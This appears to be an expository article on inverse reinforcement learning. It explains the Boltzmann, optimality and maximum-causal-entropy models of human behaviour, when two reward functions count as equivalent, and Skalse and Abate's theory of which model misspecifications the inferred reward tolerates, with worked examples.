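# Which errors in the model of human behaviour inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

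## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and the three standard models

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which is a number for each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, the reward is hard to write down. Many people can drive considerately through a town, for example, but hardly any of them could write a scoring rule for it that has no loopholes. IRL tries to infer that rule from the way they drive.

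Economists have long studied a closely related problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of IRL, a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. At any scale, inferring what people want from what they do requires assuming a rule that links the two. The assumed rule is always partly wrong, and its errors can lead the learner to misjudge what people want.

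### The setting: Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A starting distribution gives the probability of each initial state. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s') to every transition. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

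A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average discounted total that it collects:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

Three further functions measure how good states and actions are for an agent that makes no mistakes from then on. The optimal Q-function Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible ever after. It is the only function that satisfies

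Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max over a' of Q*(s', a') ].

The optimal value V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a. The optimal advantage A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the change in value from taking a instead of a best action in s. It is zero for the best actions and negative for all others.

A small environment illustrates these quantities. The agent starts in s0, where action a1 gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to state x, while a2 gives no reward and leads to state y. At x, the choice of action makes no difference. At y, one action is harmless and the other gives a reward of −5. Both states lead to an end state, which repeats forever with reward 0. The discount is 0.9.

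| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | a1 | x | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| s0 | a2 | y | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| x | a1 or a2 | end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | a1 | end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | a2 | end | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| end | a1 or a2 | end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In s0, action a2 leads to y, so Q*(s0, a2) is 0 + 0.9 × V*(y). V*(y) is 0 because an agent that makes no mistakes takes the harmless action in y, so the possible loss of 5 does not affect the value of going there.

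An optimal policy takes only best actions in every state, including states it never visits. In the example, it chooses a1 in both s0 and y, and any mixture of actions in x. A policy that chooses a1 in s0 but the worse action in y has the same expected return of 0.2, because it never reaches y, but it does not count as optimal.

### Two reasons to infer a reward

In IRL, the learner observes a policy that the demonstrator somehow derived from a reward function, and tries to infer that reward function. In practice the learner sees a finite record of states and actions, but the theory mostly assumes infinite data, so that the policy is known exactly. Even then, many reward functions fit the policy. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced the field.

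The same paper named two uses for the method, which place very different demands on it. One is imitation, where the reward is a means of getting the learner to perform the task as the demonstrator does. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat an expert, such as a driver, as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the expert's average discounted feature totals. A learner whose policy matches those totals therefore has the same expected return as the expert under the true weights, whatever they are. Many different weights can produce such a policy, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For imitation, the learner can use any of them, even if they are not the true weights.

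The other use is to find out what the demonstrator wants, and for this, successful imitation is not enough. Someone who occasionally takes the action that loses 5 at y does not want that loss, and a faithful copy of their behaviour would repeat the mistake. An assistant that had learned the reward could help them avoid it, but only if the reward correctly captured which outcomes are bad. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, two computer scientists at Oxford, have worked out most of the theory of which modelling errors IRL tolerates, mainly with this use in mind. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that a reward that misstates the demonstrator's intentions can be acceptable for imitation but not for understanding those intentions.

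### Three rules from rewards to actions

A behavioural model is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The learner assumes a model f, and the data come from the true model g. The learner searches for a reward function that f maps to the observed policy. Most IRL algorithms take f to be one of three models, which also depend on the environment through τ and γ.

**Optimality.** Under this model, which Ng and Russell used, the demonstrator takes only best actions:

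π(a | s) > 0 only if Q*(s, a) = V*(s).

The rule does not specify how to break ties, so it permits any mixture at x. It also allows no errors. If the learner ever sees the demonstrator take a2 in s0, it must conclude that a2 is at least as good as a1.

**Boltzmann rationality.** Here every action has some chance, and better actions have more. Ramachandran and Amir built the model into IRL in 2007:

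π(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a')), with the sum over all actions a' in s.

The number β is the inverse temperature, though Skalse and Abate call it the temperature. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds of one action against another equals β times the difference in their Q*-values. As β grows, the policy approaches an optimal one, and as β falls to zero, it approaches choosing uniformly at random among the actions.

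In the example with β = 1, the difference in s0 is 0.2, so the demonstrator chooses a1 with probability e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 1), about 0.55. In y the difference is 5, so the demonstrator chooses the harmless action with probability 1 / (1 + e^−5), about 0.993. In x each of the two actions has probability one half. The expected return of this policy is just under 0.10, about half the optimal return. Nearly all of the shortfall arises because the demonstrator forgoes the 0.2 in s0 about 45 per cent of the time.

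**Maximum causal entropy (MCE).** Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed this model around 2010. The demonstrator again acts at random to some degree, but the randomness is now part of what it maximises:

J_MCE(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ].

H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities in a state, which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight α > 0 sets how much that randomness is worth in units of reward. Exactly one policy maximises this objective, and Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, give its form. It looks like the Boltzmann formula with 1/α in place of β, except that a "soft" Q-function replaces Q*:

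π(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q_soft(s, a) / α), where

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γα log Σ exp(Q_soft(s', a') / α) ].

The two models differ only in that a logarithm of a sum replaces the maximum in the equation for Q*, but this change has large effects. If n actions in the next state all have the same soft value q, the logarithmic term equals q + α log n. A state with many equally good actions is therefore worth more than a state with one, even when the best available reward is the same. An MCE demonstrator values having options, and will give up some reward to reach states where a careless choice does little harm.

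A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes at every step, yet evaluates each action by Q*, as if it would make none later. With β lowered to 0.1 in the example, it takes the worse action at y about 38 per cent of the time, for an average loss of about 1.9. In s0 it ignores this loss and still compares 0.2 with 0, so it enters y almost half the time. An MCE demonstrator can randomise at x without losing reward, but at y it risks losing 5, so it chooses x more often than the reward of 0.2 alone would justify. Haarnoja and colleagues explain that the Boltzmann rule greedily favours entropy in the present step, whereas the MCE objective also favours states that will allow entropy in future. An MCE demonstrator may therefore take a suboptimal action more often than the best one, which a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator never does.

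It is debatable whether the Boltzmann rule or the MCE rule describes people better. Skalse and Abate defend MCE with a choice between two train routes. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster if the traveller catches every connection but slower otherwise. A perfect planner who is never late might take the connections, but a person who knows that things go wrong may well prefer the direct train. The Boltzmann rule does not capture this sensible preference. The objective behind the MCE rule is harder to believe. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why individuals should care about the entropy of their own policy. They prefer a derivation from economics, in which each action carries an extra payoff that the demonstrator sees and the observer does not. If these hidden payoffs follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution and are drawn afresh at every step, a demonstrator who always picks the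 best action will look to the observer exactly like an MCE demonstrator. The formula is the same, but it now describes someone who makes no mistakes and responds to payoffs the observer cannot see.

### Why all three are wrong for people

The optimality model is the most obviously flawed of the three, because people often fail to choose the best action in complex tasks. The other two models are appealing because they give every observed action a positive probability and so can account for occasional mistakes, as Gleave and Toyer explain for MCE.

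The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models allow for error only in a particular form. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator knows Q* exactly, so it has solved the planning problem perfectly and makes mistakes only in carrying out the solution. The MCE demonstrator has likewise solved its own, modified problem. People often make the opposite mistake, carrying out a poor plan correctly. Both models also use one fixed noise parameter, β or α, in every state, so a familiar choice and a confusing one have the same odds of error when the same amount is at stake.

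All three models share other faults, since each builds on the same discounted sum. Research on human choice suggests that people discount the future hyperbolically, with a steep drop for short delays and a shallow one for long delays, whereas the models discount by the constant factor γ. People are also often sensitive to risk, while the models account only for averages. Finally, people's policies change as they learn how a task works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that even earlier work designed to capture human suboptimality assumes the demonstrator's policy is fixed over time.

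Better models can shrink these errors but are unlikely to remove them. As Skalse and Abate remark, a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would also settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. IRL from human demonstrations is therefore normally misspecified, meaning that f and g differ. How much this matters depends on how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. A roughly correct model might yield a roughly correct reward, in which case the simple formulas above are good enough for many purposes. But if even a slight error in the model might produce a large error in the reward, we could not rely on any model of people that anyone is likely to write down to infer what they want.

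The answer depends on the kind of error as well as its size, so it has to be a classification of errors. Skalse and Abate (2023) framed the problem this way in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which they first posted in December 2022 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, where it won an outstanding paper award. They supposed that a learner assumes f while the demonstrator in fact behaves according to g, and asked for exactly which g the inferred reward still ranks all policies as the true reward does, or at least picks out the same optimal ones.

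## When two reward functions count as the same

The inferred reward function almost never matches the true one exactly, and it usually does not need to. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, also multiplies every policy's expected return by ten, so the best policy stays the best. A theory of tolerable errors therefore needs a standard for when two reward functions are close enough to count as the same. Skalse and Abate use two, which they abbreviate as ORD and OPT.

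### Same order, same optimal policies

Fix an environment, including its starting distribution and its discount γ. The expected return J(π) then ranks all policies from worst to best, possibly with ties. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same policy order (ORD) if, for every pair of policies π and π',

J₁(π) > J₁(π') exactly when J₂(π) > J₂(π').

Two reward functions have the same optimal policies (OPT) if, in every state, the same actions are best under both. In symbols, for every state s, the actions that maximise Q₁*(s, a) are exactly those that maximise Q₂*(s, a).

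ORD implies OPT, for a reason the theorem below will make clear. OPT does not imply ORD, even in the small environment introduced earlier, where going to x earns 0.2 and one of the actions in y loses 5. A second reward function that cuts that loss to 0.1 and is otherwise identical has the same best actions, so OPT holds. But the two reward functions rank some flawed policies differently. Suppose one policy goes to x nine times in ten and always takes the losing action when in y, while a second policy always goes to y and takes the harmless action there. The second policy's return is 0 under both reward functions. The first policy's return is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = −0.27 under the original reward and 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.171 under the new one. The first policy is therefore worse than the second under the original reward and better under the new one, so ORD fails.

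OPT is a much coarser standard than ORD. With |A| actions, each state has 2^|A| − 1 possible sets of best actions, so OPT divides the reward functions over |S| states into (2^|A| − 1)^|S| groups. The example has 3⁴ = 81 groups. ORD divides them into infinitely many, because changing the size of the loss at y, with all else equal, always changes the policy order.

### Four ways to change a reward function

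**Potential shaping.** Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this change in 1999. It takes any function Φ of states, called a potential, and sets

R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Along any path, almost all of the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount under every policy. For the same reason, Q*(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action a, and the advantage A* does not change.

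In the example, let Φ be 1 at y and 0 elsewhere. Going to y now gives an immediate reward of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for going to x. But both actions in y now give 1 less reward than before, and a loss of 1 one step later is worth 0.9 in s0, so Q*(s0, a2) is still 0.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = −10 in every state, the reward for each transition rises by 1. An agent that goes round in a loop then collects extra reward at every step, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common statement that a loop earns no shaping reward. Looping still gives the agent no advantage, because every policy's return rises by the same 10.

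**S'-redistribution.** Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, used a second kind of change, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping its expected value:

E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')] for every s and a, where τ gives the probabilities of S'.

Each action in the example has one certain outcome, so S'-redistribution can alter only the rewards of transitions that never happen. Setting R(s0, a1, y) to a million, for example, would not change any policy's expected return. Suppose instead that a1 in s0 leads to x with probability 0.8 and to y with probability 0.2, with a reward of 0.2 either way. Changing the reward to 0 for reaching x and 1 for reaching y leaves the expected reward at 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The new reward function looks like that of someone who hopes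 to end up in y, but every policy has the same expected return as before.

**Positive scaling.** This multiplies every reward by the same positive number c, and so multiplies every return by c.

**Optimality-preserving transformations.** The last kind is the most permissive. R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is some function ψ of states for which

E[R₂(s, a, S') + γψ(S')] ≤ ψ(s),

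with equality exactly when a is a best action in s under R₁. In effect, one picks any new values ψ for the states, sets the rewards of the best actions so that they attain those values, and gives all other actions any rewards that fall short. In the example, take ψ(s0) = 3, ψ(x) = 1, ψ(y) = 2 and ψ(end) = 0. Action a1 in s0 must then pay 3 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.1, while a2 may pay anything below 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2. The last column of the table shows one reward function that meets all these conditions.

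| Transition | Original | Shaped, Φ(y) = 1 | Scaled by 10 | Optimality-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, a1 → x | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| s0, a2 → y | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| x, either → end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y, a1 → end | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| y, a2 → end | −5 | −6 | −50 | 1.9 |
| end, either → end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other three changes are special cases of the fourth. Skalse and Abate show that any of the four can be undone by another change of the same kind, and that the order in which they are combined does not matter. Skalse and Abate also let a single transformation change each reward function in its own way, for instance by doubling one and tripling another.

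### The policy-order theorem

In their first paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions are equivalent under ORD exactly when some combination of three of these changes turns one into the other. They assumed that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

*Theorem.* Two reward functions have the same policy order in an environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping with γ, S'-redistribution with τ, and positive scaling.

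One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return, S'-redistribution changes no return, and scaling multiplies all returns by a positive number. Together they turn J₁ into aJ₁ + b with a > 0, which ranks policies in the same order as J₁. The three changes also preserve the best actions, because in each state they shift or scale Q* equally for every action. Given the full theorem, ORD therefore implies OPT.

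The other direction has to show that no further changes preserve the order. The proof starts from how often a policy takes each action. The discounted visit counts of a policy, also called its occupancy measure, are the numbers

m(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s at time t and takes a), summed over all times t.

Write R̄(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s, averaged over next states. Then

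J(π) = Σ m(s, a) R̄(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The Boltzmann-rational policy with β = 1 from the earlier example has m(s0, a1) ≈ 0.55 and m(y, a2) ≈ 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.0027. Its return is 0.2 × 0.55 − 5 × 0.0027, just under 0.10 as before. J is linear in the counts, which the policy determines, and the reward function gives their weights.

Next comes the shape of the set of possible counts. A policy has |A| probabilities in each state, which add up to 1, so it has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, or four in the example. There are |S||A| visit counts, eight in the example, but they cannot vary independently. The total count for a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the counts that lead into it. These |S| equations confine the counts to a flat space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. (Skalse and Abate reach the same limit by another route, through the reward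 functions that give every policy the same return.)

A policy that gives every action some chance visits every state, so dividing m(s, a) by the total for s recovers the policy from its counts. Different policies of this kind therefore have different counts, and a small change in the policy makes a small change in the counts. By invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, these counts then form an open set in the space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which means that from any point in the set one can move a little in every direction in that space and stay in the set.

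Suppose R₁ and R₂ have the same policy order. Any move within this open set that leaves J₁ unchanged must then leave J₂ unchanged too, since otherwise two policies would tie under one reward function but not under the other. The two linear functions are therefore constant along the same directions, and they also increase in the same direction. Two such functions can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so J₂ = aJ₁ + b with a > 0.

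Scaling R₁ by a multiplies every policy's return by a. Shaping the result with a potential of −b on the starting states and 0 elsewhere then adds b to every return. The resulting reward function, R₃, gives every policy the same return as R₂, so the remaining step is to find which reward functions can share the same return function J.

The open set contains |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 linearly independent lists of counts. The extra one arises because the counts of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the flat space they lie in does not pass through zero. For R₂ and R₃ to agree on all of these lists, the difference between their expected rewards must satisfy that many linear equations. There are |S||A| expected rewards, so this leaves |S| − 1 dimensions of freedom, which is 8 − 5 = 3 in the example. Potential shaping that leaves J exactly unchanged also has |S| − 1 dimensions, because a potential consists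 of |S| numbers and its average over the starting distribution must be zero. The changes to the expected rewards that such shaping can make lie inside the space of changes that preserve J, and the two spaces have equal dimension, so they are the same space. Shaping can therefore turn R₃ into a reward function with the same expected rewards as R₂. By definition, reward functions with the same expected rewards differ only by S'-redistribution, so R₂ and R₃ differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

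The policy order therefore contains far less information than the reward function. A reward function in the example has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 numbers. S'-redistribution can change it in 24 independent ways and shaping in another four, without changing the order. Four dimensions remain, and only the direction within them matters, because scaling changes the length without affecting the order.

Skalse and colleagues had already proved the matching theorem for OPT, that two reward functions have the same optimal policies if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. The proof uses only the equation for optimal values. The condition on ψ makes ψ(s) the maximum of E[R₂(s, a, S') + γψ(S')] over all actions. Only the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies that equation, so ψ must be V₂*. The actions that attain the maximum are therefore optimal under R₂, and by the definition of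 the transformation they are also optimal under R₁. Conversely, if the two reward functions have the same optimal actions, V₂* satisfies the condition on ψ. This theorem is less surprising than the one for ORD because the definition nearly restates the property it characterises, but it gives later proofs an explicit set of transformations to work with.

### Unvisited states and starting points

An optimal policy must take a best action even in states it never visits, so OPT depends on those states too. Suppose a second reward function swaps the rewards of the two actions in y, so that a1 loses 5 and a2 is harmless. The same policies still have the highest expected return, because they all go to x. But the two reward functions differ under OPT, because the best action in y has changed.

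Skalse and Abate first defined an optimal policy as one that maximises J, although their proofs compared the best actions in every state. Their 2024 paper explicitly requires an optimal policy to choose a best action in every state. This stricter requirement makes no difference for an agent that always starts in s0 and never errs, but it matters if something pushes the agent off course into y.

The stricter definition also makes OPT independent of where the agent starts, since Q* does not depend on the starting distribution. ORD is independent of it too, even though the ranking itself can change with the starting distribution. For example, suppose one policy goes to x but would take the losing action in y, and another goes to y and avoids that action. Starting from s0, the first policy is better, with a return of 0.2 against 0. If the agent starts in y half the time, the first policy's return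 drops to 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.4, and the second is better. But the three changes in the theorem do not depend on the starting distribution, so two reward functions that give the same ranking for one starting distribution also give the same ranking as each other for every other one from which the agent can reach all states, though that ranking may differ from the first.

### Other discounts and transition functions

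No such freedom exists for γ and τ. The shaped reward in the table has the same policy order as the original when γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.5, the loss of 1 in y is discounted to 0.5 in s0, so going to y is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. This is more than the 0.2 for going to x, so the best action in s0 changes. S'-redistribution also depends on τ. In the version with the unreliable action, one reward function gave 0.2 on arrival in either state and the other gave 1 only on arrival in y. If a1 becomes reliable and always leads to x, it still yields 0.2 under the first but nothing under the second, where the two actions in s0 then tie.

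A stricter standard requires two reward functions to have the same policy order under every τ. Of the two transformations, only shaping works regardless of τ, but Skalse and Abate show that reward functions that meet this standard can differ by more than shaping and scaling. Let R₁ give a reward of 1 if action a1 in state s1 leads back to s1, and 0.5 if it leads to s2. Let R₂ give 0.5 and 1 instead, and let both give 0 for everything else. Under any τ, only a1 in s1 can have a nonzero expected reward, which is either positive under both functions or zero under both. So J₂ is always a positive multiple of J₁, with a factor that depends on τ, and the policy orders agree. But no scaling turns 1 and 0.5 into 0.5 and 1, and any shaping would change the zeros elsewhere.

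The two reward functions differ on whether it is better for a1 to lead to s1 or to s2. The agent cannot choose where a1 leads, so this difference never affects the ranking of policies. Revealing it would require preferences between arbitrary lotteries over whole paths. Skalse and Abate prove that reward functions which give the same preferences over all such lotteries, from any given state, differ exactly by shaping and scaling. They leave open which reward functions share a policy order under every τ.

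Skalse and Abate's example is consistent with the classic 1999 result on shaping and with its converse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* restates the converse as saying that shaping is necessary, up to scaling and a constant, for changes that must preserve optimal policies without any assumptions about the transitions or the reward. The example concerns one particular pair of reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and adding their difference to some other reward function could well change the best actions.

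### Is ORD too strict, or OPT too lax?

OPT is enough if the optimiser finds an exactly optimal policy in the environment where the learner observed the demonstrator. In practice optimisers usually stop short of the optimum, and OPT places no limit on how bad the result may be. Suppose the true loss at y is 0.1 and the learner infers a loss of 5, so that OPT holds. A policy that always goes to y and is careful there has a return of 0. Under the learned reward, returns range from −4.5 to 0.2, so this policy is 96 per cent of the way from worst to best, and an engineer might reasonably stop there. Under the true reward, returns range from −0.09 to 0.2, and the same policy is only 31 per cent of the way up. ORD rules this out, because if one J is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, every policy is the same percentage of the way up both ranges.

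ORD requires two reward functions to agree on every pair of policies, including pairs that nobody would consider and pairs that are almost equally good. If the true loss at y is 5 and the learner infers 4.9, ORD fails. For most purposes this error is harmless, because any two policies that the two reward functions rank differently are within 0.09 of each other in true return, on a scale that spans 4.7.

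OPT can be too strict in the same way. Both actions in x are equally good, so a learner that adds 0.001 to the reward of one of them changes the set of optimal policies, but anyone who acts on the learned reward would lose nothing.

For some uses even ORD is too weak. The behaviour of an agent that chooses its actions by the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β depends on the scale of the reward, but rewards that differ only in scale are equivalent under ORD. With β = 1, the agent chooses a1 in s0 about 55 per cent of the time under the original reward, but 88 per cent of the time if every reward is ten times as large. Skalse and Abate regard ORD and OPT as informative in almost any context, but allow for other standards. If the learned reward will be used to compute one thing, such as this agent's policy, the natural requirement is that it give the same result as the true reward.

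If a behavioural model preserves ORD under some error, its user can optimise the learned reward imperfectly and still trust the ranking of policies, as long as the environment stays the same. If the model preserves only OPT, the user can trust only the exact optimum. A failure under either standard may be serious or may involve only policies of nearly equal value, and telling these cases apart requires a graded distance between reward functions.

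## What it means for a model to tolerate an error

Many algorithms fit a reward function to behaviour, and they differ in how they search and which answers they prefer. Skalse and Abate set those differences aside and describe a learner by its behavioural model alone. The demonstrator has a true reward function R* and follows the policy g(R*). The learner assumes f, and settles on some reward function R_H for which

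f(R_H) = g(R*).

The learner returns a reward function R_H that would have produced the observed policy if f were the right model. If several reward functions fit, the learner may return any of them.

In the same small environment, a learner might assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, while the demonstrator follows that rule in s0 but is distracted in y, where its β is only 0.1. The demonstrator then takes the losing action in y about 38 per cent of the time. From that frequency, the learner infers a loss of 0.5, when the true loss is 5. The inferred reward keeps the same best actions but changes the order of the policies. The earlier policy that goes to x nine times in ten and always takes the losing action in y has a true return of −0.27. Under the inferred reward its return is 0.135, which is higher than the 0 from always going to y and being careful there. If the demonstrator's β had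 been 0.1 in every state, the learner would have inferred every reward at a tenth of its true value, and the order would have stayed the same.

The functions f and g can also return something other than a policy, such as a Q-function or a ranking of paths from best to worst, so the definitions and lemmas below also cover learning from people's comparisons of outcomes. But they must give exactly one output for each reward function. An optimal demonstrator does not quite fit this requirement, because it can break ties in many ways. Skalse and Abate suggest assuming that the demonstrator breaks ties by some fixed rule, which the learner need not know. The learner's model then tolerates optimal demonstrators in general if it tolerates them under every such rule.

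### The ambiguity of a model

The ambiguity of a model f, written Am(f), is the grouping of reward functions that puts R₁ and R₂ in the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). No amount of data from f can distinguish two reward functions in the same group.

The four reward functions from the earlier table of transformations show how such groupings compare. The table below gives the policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 for each function.

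| Reward function | Chance of a1 in s0 | Chance of a1 in y | Same policy order as original? | Same best actions as original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.993 | yes | yes |
| Shaped, Φ(y) = 1 | 0.55 | 0.993 | yes | yes |
| Scaled by 10 | 0.88 | over 0.999 | yes | yes |
| Optimality-preserving | 0.55 | 0.52 | no | yes |

The Boltzmann-rational model sorts the four reward functions into three groups, since only the original and the shaped version give the same policy. ORD sorts them into two groups and OPT into one. Each Boltzmann group lies inside an ORD group, so a learner that needs only the policy order does not need to tell the members of a Boltzmann group apart. A model is unambiguous up to P, where P is a standard such as ORD or OPT, if any two reward functions that it maps to the same policy are equivalent under P. The optimality model is not unambiguous up to ORD, because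 it gives the same best actions for all four reward functions even though the last has a different policy order.

Ambiguity also describes how precisely a task needs the reward to be known, since reward functions that give the same result are interchangeable for that task. Skalse and colleagues had already used this idea to compare data sources with the tasks they might serve. A source is good enough for a task if it is no more ambiguous than the task allows. Anything computed from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source. For example, the optimal values V* can be computed from Q*, so reward functions with the same Q* also have the same V*, and if Q* is too ambiguous for a task, V* is too.

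### Four conditions for tolerance

A model f tolerates a model g, relative to P, if four conditions hold. Skalse and Abate then call f "P-robust to misspecification with g".

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent under P.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent under P.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward function.

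Equivalence here is all or nothing, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows an error up to some threshold.

Condition 1, the central part of the definition, requires that if R₂ is the true reward and the learner explains the data with R₁, then R₁ is as good as R₂ for the purpose that P represents. The obvious objection is that this is a worst-case standard. It covers every possible true reward, including ones that nobody has, and every reward function that fits the data, including ones that a sensible learner would never return because, for example, it might prefer simpler ones.

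Skalse and Abate prove that the learner's preferences do not affect which errors are tolerable. Suppose that f maps R₁ and R₂ to the same policy, and that the learner always infers the same R_H from this policy. For the learner to be right in both cases, R_H must be equivalent to both R₁ and R₂, so R₁ and R₂ must be equivalent to each other. A preference therefore cannot make up for a model that is too ambiguous. If the model is not too ambiguous, all the reward functions that fit are equivalent, so it does not matter which one the learner prefers. The part of the complaint about unlikely true rewards is harder to dismiss. Addressing it requires an assumption about what people can want, which can rule out some of the cases in which a model fails.

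**The data must be possible under the model.** If no reward function satisfies f(R_H) = g(R*), the abstract learner has no answer. For instance, a learner whose model allows only deterministic policies may see a demonstrator who sometimes takes one action and sometimes another. It might treat the actions as tied, ignore the rarer one or stop with an error. Skalse and Abate want results that hold for every algorithm based on f, so they exclude such cases. Without condition 2, moreover, a demonstrator whose policies were all impossible under f would satisfy condition 1 automatically, because f(R₁) = g(R₂) would never hold.

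This is the most debatable of the four conditions, because real learners seldom stop when the data contradict their model. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator gives every action a positive probability, so a demonstrator who never takes a2 in s0 is impossible under that model, but most software would infer that a2 is very unlikely. In their first paper on the subject, Skalse and Abate expected that one could drop the requirement of positive probabilities for "most reasonable algorithms", though in the 2024 paper they wrote "many" instead of "most".

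How much one can drop depends on the standard. Suppose a learner assumes β = 1 and looks for the reward function that makes the data most probable, but the demonstrator is optimal. The fit keeps improving as the inferred gap between a1 and a2 in s0 grows, so the size of the gap depends on a penalty on large rewards or on when the search stops. The learner still gets the best action in s0 right. It also gets x right if the demonstrator mixes evenly between the two equally good actions there, but if the demonstrator always picks the same one, the learner will conclude that the other is worse. The learner can therefore often cope with impossible data under OPT. It cannot do so under ORD, because the policy order depends on the relative sizes of the gaps in s0 and y, and the data contain no information about those sizes.

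Condition 3 requires f to be unambiguous up to P, so that a learner using f would succeed on data from f itself. Skalse and Abate use an example with four reward functions to argue that this matters even when the data come from g. In the example, R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, and so are R₃ and R₄, but neither R₁ nor R₂ is equivalent to R₃ or R₄.

| Reward function | Policy under f | Policy under g |
|---|---|---|
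| R₁ | π₁ | π₁ |
| R₂ | π₂ | π₁ |
| R₃ | π₂ | π₃ |
| R₄ | π₃ | π₃ |

If a learner assumes f, it cannot tell R₂ from R₃, which is a serious confusion. The problem arises only when the learner sees π₂, which g never produces. When it sees π₁, it infers R₁, and the true reward is R₁ or R₂. When it sees π₃, it infers R₄, and the true reward is R₃ or R₄. Every inference is correct up to equivalence, but only because π₂ never appears. Skalse and Abate regard this success as spurious and rule it out.

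Condition 3 is reasonable but optional. It can make f count as intolerant of g even if a learner based on f would correctly interpret people who behave like g. This happens only when f can produce policies that g cannot. If g can produce every policy that f can, condition 3 follows from condition 1, because whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), some R₃ has g(R₃) equal to the same policy, and both R₁ and R₂ must be equivalent to R₃. Under condition 3, a model that is too ambiguous tolerates no errors by definition, however well it might do on a particular g.

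Condition 4 only requires f and g to differ, so that there is an error to tolerate. If they were the same, condition 2 would hold automatically, and conditions 1 and 3 would both reduce to the requirement that f is unambiguous up to P. A model that tolerates no error can therefore still give perfect answers when it is exactly right.

### The factorisation lemma

The definition is hard to apply directly, because finding out what f tolerates would require testing every conceivable g against every pair of reward functions. Skalse and Abate replace this search with a calculation.

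*Lemma.* Suppose f is unambiguous up to P. Then f tolerates g if and only if g differs from f and there is a transformation t of reward functions such that

g(R) = f(t(R)) and t(R) is equivalent to R under P, for every R.

For the first direction, suppose f tolerates g. For any reward function R, the policy g(R) is possible under f, so some reward function R' satisfies f(R') = g(R). Let t(R) be one such R'. This defines t for every R, and g(R) = f(t(R)). By condition 1, t(R) is therefore equivalent to R.

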